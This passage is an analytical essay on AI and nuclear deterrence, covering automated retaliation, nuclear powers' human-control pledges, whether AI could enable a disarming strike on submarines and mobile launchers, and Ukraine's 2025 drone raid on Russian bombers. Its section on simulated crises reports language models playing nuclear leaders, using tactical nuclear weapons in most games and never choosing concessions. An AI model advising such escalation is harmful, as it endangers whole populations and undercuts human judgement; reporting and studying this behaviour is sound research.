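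AI may also make it more tempting to remove people from the decision. A state that fears decapitation has the same reason to automate retaliation that the Soviet Union had. Another reason to automate is that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them, according to an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025). A leader could use such a system to convince an enemy that retaliation was certain, but would have less power to stop it after a false alarm.

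The risk of a mistaken launch should fall if governments use the minutes AI saves to give the leader more time to decide, but it will probably rise if they use them to respond faster. Secure submarines matter more than either choice, because they remove most of the need to decide before the warheads land.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

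On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model that the change was an accident.

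The models used nuclear weapons readily. At least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

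GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threshold for threatening strategic strikes. This is worrying because a leader may have to make a nuclear decision in ten minutes. However, Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The deadlines were also set in turns, which is quite different from having only minutes to decide.

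The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is much larger but simpler. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

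In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended using them less than 2 per cent of the time. On average, models recommended either a threat or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

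The answers were also too unstable to be much use in a crisis. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent of the questions it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Nuclear use is far more common in Payne's games than in the benchmark, even though GPT-5.2 was tested in both. Repetition explains some of the gap. If each side made about 16 decisions and had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon each time, at least one would be used in a little under half of the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models played to win against an opponent that was also escalating, while models in the benchmark make a single recommendation from a fixed list.

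Neither study shows how experienced human leaders would have answered the same questions. Neither tested whether a model could judge if a doubtful warning of a missile attack was real, as Petrov had to. The accidents in Payne's games come closest, and the opponent had no reliable way to tell them from deliberate attacks. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is that they will influence the advice given to the people who do.

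### What the nuclear powers have said about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, though their wording varies considerably. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the statements.

| State | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Repeated in May 2026 |
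| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the nuclear field | 2026 |
| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons systems | November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | August 2022 |
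| India | Nuclear decisions remain under human control | February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Support for meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | In reply to a December 2024 UN resolution |

The American and French wording covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire. Britain accepted similar language in a joint paper with both countries in 2022. A promise that covers only the final decision is weaker, because an AI system could misread the warning data and a person could then approve a response to an attack that isn't happening. The best-known agreement between rivals covers only the decision. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

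The nuclear powers have been much less willing to accept outside rules. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding resolution that demands human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States voted against it.

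President Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would presumably include a nuclear launch, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

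Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have no shared definition of it and no way to enforce it. He wants them to discuss technical barriers against AI-enabled escalation and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. None of the seven statements sets a minimum time for the human decision, so a president who heard a one-minute briefing and approved the first option on an AI-written list would still count as a human in the loop.

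## Using AI to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces

A disarming strike is a first strike that destroys or disables enough of the enemy's nuclear force to prevent serious retaliation. A government that feared one could no longer safely wait to find out whether a doubtful warning was real. AI might help an attacker find the targets, which is a large part of the difficulty. No country has tried such a strike against a nuclear power, but since 2025 specialists have debated whether a country with much better AI than its rivals could succeed.

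### What the attacker must do at once

In a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever they launch. It would probably have to try all three together, since none is likely to work completely.

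An attacker already knows where the silos are, but only a near-direct hit destroys one. According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026), planners generally assign two warheads to each silo. Silo crews can also launch their missiles on warning of an attack, so the attacker needs weapons that arrive very quickly or some way to delay the launch order.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or under cloud. Image-recognition software is well suited to finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and the software can train on the many photographs of launchers China has paraded through Beijing. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that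 narrows the area saves warheads for other targets.

A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads and stay underwater for months. To search for one, AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and from satellite radar that may pick up a wake.

The networks that carry launch orders are harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, but also the most uncertain. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, so deep that locating them helps an attacker little. A cyberattack might mainly give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining launchers. Arrangements such as Britain's sealed letters and Russia's Perimeter might allow retaliation even after a completely successful cyberattack.

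Missile defences would have to intercept any missiles that survived the attack. AI could help to predict the paths of incoming missiles and tell warheads from decoys, but an enemy has a strong reason to hide or falsify the test data that such a system would learn from.

### The arithmetic of a hundred weapons

Suppose the victim has 100 weapons it could retaliate with, and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100(1 − p) weapons survive. The chance that none survives is p^100.

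| Chance of destroying each weapon (p) | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 74% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target has less than a one per cent chance of destroying them all. On average, five weapons survive, each of which could devastate a city. The last column shows why a worried state might build more weapons.

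A high p is also harder to reach than it looks, because the attacker must succeed at several steps. If finding a weapon, tracking it, reaching it in time and destroying it each have a 99 per cent chance of success, p is only about 0.96, and the chance that none of the 100 weapons survives is about 2 per cent.

If p is 0.95 and missile defences stop nine in ten of the surviving weapons, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, says that missile defence is what makes such a strike viable. Existing defences are far too small for this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each warhead would give the United States about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but would use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads.

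Strategists disagree about how many surviving nuclear weapons an attacker could accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine tenths would achieve little. But American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. Acton and Panda describe the same disagreement but don't try to settle it, because there is almost no evidence. Even a leader who shared the view behind American policy would not necessarily start a war expecting to lose two cities.

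### Shared weaknesses and shared errors

The table assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently, but weapons often survive or are destroyed together. Suppose the 100 weapons are on five submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. Five weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent in the table. In the other 23 per cent of cases, at least 20 weapons survive.

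A weakness shared by a whole fleet works in the same way. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Anyone who could find one had a good chance of finding the next. The US Navy became good at tracking them, though Winter-Levy judges that it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale goes further, saying the navy could track almost all of the Soviet missile submarines.

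The attacker can make shared errors as well. If a single program identifies every launcher, one type of decoy may fool it everywhere. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the program works perfectly, so that p is 1, and a 50 per cent chance that the enemy has learned to deceive it, so that p is 0.9. The average p is still 0.95, and five weapons still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is about 50 per cent, and if the deception works, about ten survive.

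So if the average p stays the same, anything that makes the weapons more likely to survive or be destroyed together raises the chance of complete success above p^100. This is because the average of p^100 over the possible values of p is never lower than the hundredth power of the average p. A very bad failure also becomes more likely.

An attacker that estimates p from simulations might underestimate the danger of striking if it forgets that the simulations could all be wrong in the same way. Suppose it believes that p is 0.999, but there is a one in ten chance that the enemy has found a trick that lowers p to 0.9. The chance of complete success is then 81 per cent instead of the 90 per cent the attacker expects, and the average number of survivors is about 1.1 instead of 0.1.

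States keep several kinds of nuclear weapon so that a single weakness doesn't expose them all. For example, a method that finds every submarine does not help an enemy destroy missile silos. Britain, however, relies on submarines alone and may have only one at sea. An enemy that destroyed the others in port would have only one submarine left to find, which would make the attack much easier.

### The dispute over a large AI lead

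Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive because each task is physically difficult, the attacker must complete all of them together, and the defender will respond to every improvement. They make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. In that case, a disarming strike could become possible, but only if one country can turn its AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt.

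Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large lead in AI could be enough to make a disarming strike possible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that expense, rather than physics, has prevented such a strike. It forecasts that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware to about a tenth, and the leading country could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once. AI agents already finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the programming gains may come sooner than forecast, but the hardware gains are much less certain.

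In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) are undecided about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would threaten nuclear deterrence. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the country that builds it first will not rule the world, but that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whichever country builds it first, because countries will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. They also warn against imagining an AI so powerful that no task is too hard for it.

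Acton and Panda, two nuclear specialists at Carnegie, give AI much less attention. They expect China's use of AI in surveillance to worry American planners because it might threaten, or seem to threaten, the survival of American nuclear forces, especially submarines. A perceived threat matters too, because a government that believes its submarines are exposed may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

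### Can AI find the submarines?

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-pitched sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier while designers make submarines quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with one another. Goldstein and Salib argue that AGI may greatly improve the sensors but can't make an engine's noise carry better through churning water.

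Pimpale proposes searching for submarines from above. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect, and some lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. A large enough group of satellites could watch the oceans almost continuously. Pimpale concedes that this would reveal a submarine only for a while and that underwater drones would then have to follow it. Today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves, and many would have to operate in waters that the enemy patrols.

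Forecasts differ on whether missile submarines can stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned in its subtitle that avoiding detection may prove impossible. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* expects AI to help thousands of uncrewed vessels find and follow submarines. Stefanick (2025) concludes instead that protection will probably improve faster than the threats and that missile submarines should remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. A navy can also use the kinds of sensors that threaten its submarines to discover who is following them.

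Stefanick's view seems more likely for at least the next decade, because an attacker must find every submarine at sea at the same moment and track each one until a weapon arrives. But hiding at sea doesn't protect every country's submarines equally. American submarines sail straight into two oceans, while Russian and Chinese ones generally stay closer to home, where their own navies can guard them but an enemy has less water to search.

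### Mobile launchers and the hunt in Iran

The American and Israeli air war against Iran in the spring of 2026 offers some evidence about hunting mobile launchers. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, and it is unclear how much AI contributed to the search. But two of the world's best air forces had weeks to hunt for the launchers, and they had largely destroyed Iran's air defences.

The United States and Israel did not find all of Iran's missile launchers. In mid-March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed roughly two thirds of them, a figure that had barely changed after a week of heavy bombing (The Express Tribune, *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). In early April, according to The Soufan Center (2026), sources familiar with American intelligence thought about half of the launchers were intact, while Israeli officials thought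 20 to 25 per cent still worked. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, later estimated that Iran had lost about half. American intelligence assessed in May that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report relayed in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*.

The early estimates differed partly because Israel removed launchers trapped in tunnels from its count, while the United States still included them (Israel Hayom, 2026). This matters for a disarming strike because a trapped launcher can be used again once someone digs it out. By May, Iran had regained operational control of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to The New Arab.

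Even the most favourable Israeli figure corresponds to a p of about 0.8, which would leave 20 launchers out of 100. The Iranians had some success in firing and then moving before anyone could track them, according to the television station KQ2. The damage still helped the Americans and Israelis by reducing Iran's rate of fire, but that would be little help in a nuclear war.

A nuclear attacker could destroy a wider area around each suspected position, so Iran's experience doesn't apply directly to a nuclear attack. But technical studies also suggest that the side that hides has the advantage. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald concludes that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles survivable today. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds that cheap or existing countermeasures can defeat tracking by satellite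 radar.

These studies matter less if the strike comes in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrisons, where an attacker knows their positions. The attacker would then have to find only the few submarines at sea, so Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. A state can protect itself by keeping some launchers on the road all the time, but this costs money and makes accidents with nuclear weapons more likely.

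### AI on the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that better computers can't be relied on to lift the fog of war. Lin (2025), in a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains why. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so an analyst must decide which data to ignore. That requires a theory that the data themselves can't supply, and if the theory is wrong, more data may not help.

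The other reason, from computer science, is that working out where the enemy's forces are may take too long. Many different arrangements of those forces could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors rule some of them out, but each new reading must also fit with all the others, and in the worst case the calculation grows too fast for any computer to keep up. A strike planner needs the answer within minutes or hours. Lin notes that the worst case may never arise, and that computers can often find an approximate answer with much less computation. This weakens Geist's argument for ordinary battles, but less so for a disarming strike, because a method that finds 95 of 100 launchers still misses five.

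Geist also thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which deceive an enemy by combining faked images and recordings with false radar and other signals. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine and change their sound as they move. Much simpler methods also work. A navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and an army can build dummy launchers or hang nets over a road.

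Pimpale replies that the country with better AI would find answers to each trick faster than its enemy could invent new ones. This would be decisive if hiding were as difficult as seeking, but some ways of hiding, such as hanging a net, don't require advanced AI. The greater danger is that the defender wouldn't know when a decoy or other trick had stopped working, and might go on trusting it. Winter-Levy points out that a country could suddenly become much better at analysing pictures it already collects, and nobody outside would see any change.

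### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can test a missile or a satellite, but it can't practise sinking another country's submarines. It also can't test malicious software on the enemy's real launch network, because the enemy might mistake the test for the start of a war. It has to build a model of the network instead and guess at whatever the enemy has kept secret.

To be 95 per cent confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Simulations could supply that many trials, but they would all rely on the same guesses about the enemy, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether those guesses were wrong.

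The defender is better placed because, as Lin observes, it knows its own forces and can test its decoys and hiding places against a simulated attacker, while the real attacker must plan without knowing what it will face. Pimpale accepts that AI research eventually slows down because people can't run experiments fast enough. The missile defences in the plan are partly meant to cover errors in the strike, but nobody could rehearse them against a full enemy salvo either.

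Lalwani asks us to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. For a first strike to follow, the president would have to believe this and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. Most leaders would presumably refuse, but one who expected to lose a war anyway, or who cared little about losing a city or two, might go ahead.

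### How long the hardware takes

Most of Pimpale's plan requires new factories, though better analysis of existing pictures does not. Pimpale estimates that a country could be ready two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. This estimate depends on how much AI reduces costs, and the published figures give some reason for doubt.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. An interceptor that cost $100,000 would reverse this, but the price would have to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two prices equal. The United States has historically needed several interceptors to stop one warhead reliably, as Acton and Panda note, so equal prices would still favour the side that builds missiles.

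Even the tenfold fall in costs would require more than automating research and administration. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, in which these make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production, and Pimpale expects some of this. For example, a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

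Production capacity is another limit. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would take three years to build, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on the same problem, calls this optimistic. An attacker may also need more warheads, and Acton and Panda think the United States would need decades to expand production substantially. The country wants to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year, but its main laboratory for the work has recently made fewer than ten.

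Slow construction can hurt the defender too. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that builders began America's first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and should finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI exposed a weakness in the submarines, the navy could change their routes and tactics fairly quickly, but it couldn't replace the fleet that fast.

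Much then depends on how far ahead the leading country is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead would be decisive, because a rival slightly behind could still defend itself, and rivals can steal AI models. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished a two-year building programme. Russia has almost no AI industry and would find it much harder to keep up. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the smaller nuclear powers the most exposed.

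A visible building programme would also give the other side years of warning, which it could use to build more missiles, disperse its launchers, sabotage its rival's AI projects or, in the extreme case, bomb the rival's data centres. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident of their second strike to be more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that speed up escalation. As in Hobbes's problem of distrust, a government that fears being disarmed in five years has a reason to act now, even if the attack would never have worked.

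### A state that is disarmed but still exists

A successful disarming strike would not necessarily destroy the state it hit. Pimpale thinks that very accurate missiles with small warheads could keep the death toll to tens of thousands, where older weapons would have killed millions. The victim's government, army and cities might survive. But the state would have no way to answer a nuclear threat, and the attacker would still have the weapons to make one.

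Goldstein and Salib suggest that the sole remaining nuclear power could demand tribute or annex large territories. It might not have to fire. Pimpale considers a country that openly builds the means to disarm its rival and waits for the rival to give in. The attacker would then need less certainty that a strike would work, because the victim only has to fear that it would. But the victim would have time to prepare, and might decide that the attacker was bluffing.

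Winter-Levy doubts that such power would translate easily into control. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to dictate terms to Moscow. It later lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These cases show that a country can resist an enemy unwilling to use its nuclear weapons, but they are weaker evidence that a country could resist an attacker that has just launched hundreds of them.

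Of the four claims behind the no-sudden-death premise, a disarming strike most clearly defeats the claim that war is a series of blows with time to reconsider. The strike would do the decisive damage before the target could make a new decision. The target would still have the army, territory and allies that Clausewitz relied on, but its army and territory could not stop the attacker from destroying its cities. Only an ally with its own nuclear weapons could restore the balance, which is why a country attacking the United States might have to disarm Britain and France as well.

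If the strike came without usable warning, the claim about keeping guard would also fail. The claim that a state's defence doesn't depend on any one member would still hold, because any one weapon could be used to retaliate, so the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. Recovery would also remain possible, since the victim's engineers would still know how to build nuclear weapons and could replace them within some years. But the attacker would have strong reasons to forbid this and the means to enforce the ban.

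By Spinoza's test, the victim would no longer be its own master, because it would fear another state's power. It would cease to exist as a state only if the attacker then annexed it or ruled it through others, which would take much longer than the strike.

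## Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers, and autonomous swarms

On 1 June 2025, in what it called Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers at several air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine wanted to destroy them because they were firing conventional missiles at its cities, not because it wanted to disarm Russia. Even so, the raid is the best evidence so far of how a surprise attack on part of a large nuclear force might go.

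### How the drones reached the bases

According to RBC-Ukraine, Vasyl Malyuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), told reporters that the operation took one year, six months and nine days. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how agents smuggled about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia, hid the drones in wooden cabins and loaded the cabins onto trucks. Russian drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plot parked the trucks at fuel stations and in lay-bys near the bases. On the afternoon of 1 June, the SBU opened the cabin roofs by remote control and 117 drones flew out. The trucks then self-destructed.

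The SBU took care to keep the plot secret. Malyuk said each operative handled one part of the work and knew nothing about the other parts, as Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025) reported. The agents left Russia on the eve of the attack, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025).

The Security Service of Ukraine's official account, *June 1, 2025*, lists four bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo nearer Moscow. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence-intelligence company Janes, adds a fifth, Ukrainka in the far east, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

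People did most of the flying. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack used 117 drones and the same number of operators, according to UNITED24 Media. The pilots were outside Russia, watching video from a webcam on each drone and sending commands over Russia's mobile phone networks. Delays in the connection make a small drone hard to hold steady, so an open-source autopilot program called ArduPilot kept each drone level and on course between commands.

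AI played a smaller and less certain part. The SBU said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically at the target. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) relays reports that the planners trained software on old Soviet bombers in museums to recognise their weak spots. CSIS thinks this software probably helped the pilots aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own. With reliable mobile coverage, Ukraine could probably have done much the same damage without AI.

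### What the raid destroyed

The SBU says the drones destroyed 41 aircraft. The office of the President of Ukraine says they damaged 41, which is a much weaker claim. Outside estimates of the number destroyed are far lower. A NATO official put it at 10 to 13, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11 of them, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*.

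The attack most likely destroyed about a dozen aircraft. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images from before and after it, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports 15 destroyed. TWZ's *Latest On Russian Aircraft Loss Assessments From Ukrainian Drone Strikes* points out that satellite images don't show small shrapnel holes, so all these counts may leave out some damage.

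Ukraine also said it had hit 34 per cent of Russia's strategic bombers. If 41 aircraft were 34 per cent of the fleet, the fleet numbered about 120. Janes counted 12 destroyed aircraft, including one transport plane, so by its count the raid destroyed 11 bombers, or about 9 per cent of the fleet.

The warning time was close to zero because the drones took off just outside the bases, too near for Russia's air defences to react. The attack lasted a few hours at most. Recovery time depends on whether recovery means restoring the fleet or being able to strike again. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95, the type with the most losses, so it can't replace those bombers, and Zelensky expected repairs to the damaged aircraft to take years. But Russia never stopped bombing Ukraine. It moved its bombers farther away, and in November 2026 a Ukrainian air force spokesman said they could still fly back to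 European Russia within half a day and prepare another strike (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*).

### A short attack with a long preparation

Russia had more than 18 months to discover the plot, but it missed every sign and so had only moments to respond once the roofs opened. A customs officer who searched the right crate, or a driver who looked under a cabin roof, could have given Russia weeks or months of warning.

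If the authorities had a 5 per cent chance of uncovering the plot each month, the chance that it stayed secret for 18 months would be 0.95^18, or about 40 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each month, it would be 15 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and the SBU's precautions must have lowered it, but a plan that takes a long time gives the victim many chances to stop it.

The victim of a nuclear missile attack doesn't get these chances, because the attacker built the missiles openly years earlier and keeps them ready. The victim can only discover the decision to fire. Kuwait had a warning in 1990 but was too weak to use it, whereas Russia could easily have stopped a few trucks if it had known where they were.

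AI could shorten some of the preparation, such as choosing targets, planning routes and writing the control software. It would help less with the physical work, since someone still has to get explosives across a border, rent a warehouse and load the trucks. The defender can also use AI to search freight and customs records for odd shipments. Spiderweb has made such a plot harder to repeat, because Russian guards now know to look inside trucks.

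### Bombers in the open and missiles out of reach

Spiderweb worked because the bombers were parked outdoors. Each drone carried two charges weighing 1.6 kilograms in total, according to RBC-Ukraine. That is enough to pierce an aircraft's thin skin and ignite its fuel. The same charges would do almost no damage to a missile silo, and a drone of this kind could not reach a submarine at sea.

Most of Russia's nuclear force was therefore safe. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. The warheads at bomber bases make up about 11 per cent of the total, and the bombers don't normally carry them. If the raid had destroyed every bomber in Russia, nearly 1,600 warheads would have remained on missiles, many of them ready to launch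 within minutes.

The raid still risked nuclear escalation. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which Kristensen and colleagues summarise, permits a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites if their loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear retaliation. Russian leaders could have argued that Spiderweb qualified. They didn't respond with nuclear weapons, perhaps because the raid had barely affected their ability to retaliate. A country with fewer missiles and most of its nuclear weapons on aircraft might have reacted differently.

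China may draw a more worrying lesson from the raid. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes from Spiderweb and Israel's attacks on Iranian missile launchers in June 2025 that strategic forces are becoming harder to protect. China has only a few nuclear-capable bombers and depends heavily on mobile missiles. In the article's model of an American nuclear strike in the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers survive even if China has put its forces on high alert, and they carry fewer than 30 working warheads.

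In the same analysis, CSIS concludes that such an attack would remain very difficult. The United States would have to hold back about half its deployed arsenal in case of war with Russia, and it could not count on controlling the air over China, which it would need to do to hunt launchers with aircraft or drones. But Chinese planners can't be sure of this, and CSIS expects them to become more suspicious of new American precision weapons and more reluctant to negotiate over arms. CSIS also recommends investing in protection for American bombers, which are badly protected now, because this would help them survive without threatening anyone else's weapons.

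### Where autonomous swarms stand

In the strict sense, an autonomous swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and act without a human pilot for each, though news reports often call any large drone attack a swarm. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, explains that a hundred drones flying fixed routes at the same time are only a large salvo. They come close to being a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets among themselves after losses. Spiderweb was not a swarm, because its drones did not coordinate with one another.

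Neither Russia nor Ukraine uses swarms on a large scale. Russia makes thousands of long-range attack drones a month and sends hundreds at a time, but there is no public evidence that they assign targets among themselves in flight. Ukraine is ahead in coordination. With Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, an operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones divide the scouting and attacking among themselves and adjust when some are lost. These groups are still small, however, with perhaps three to 25 drones.

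Individual drones have become more autonomous. Many newer ones can keep following a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds and chooses its own targets, and says that Ukrainian forces intercepted one in October 2025. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concludes from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet does everything from navigation to the final strike without a pilot. The two accounts may differ mainly over how reliably a drone must choose its targets to count as fully autonomous. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks battles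 with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones are plausible within a few years.

For now, software commonly does the routine flying and a person does the difficult part. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026) described cargo drones that take off one after another and fly computer-planned routes without satellite navigation. One operator oversees the whole group and steers by hand only in the last minutes. A battalion that uses the system doubled its deliveries in a month.

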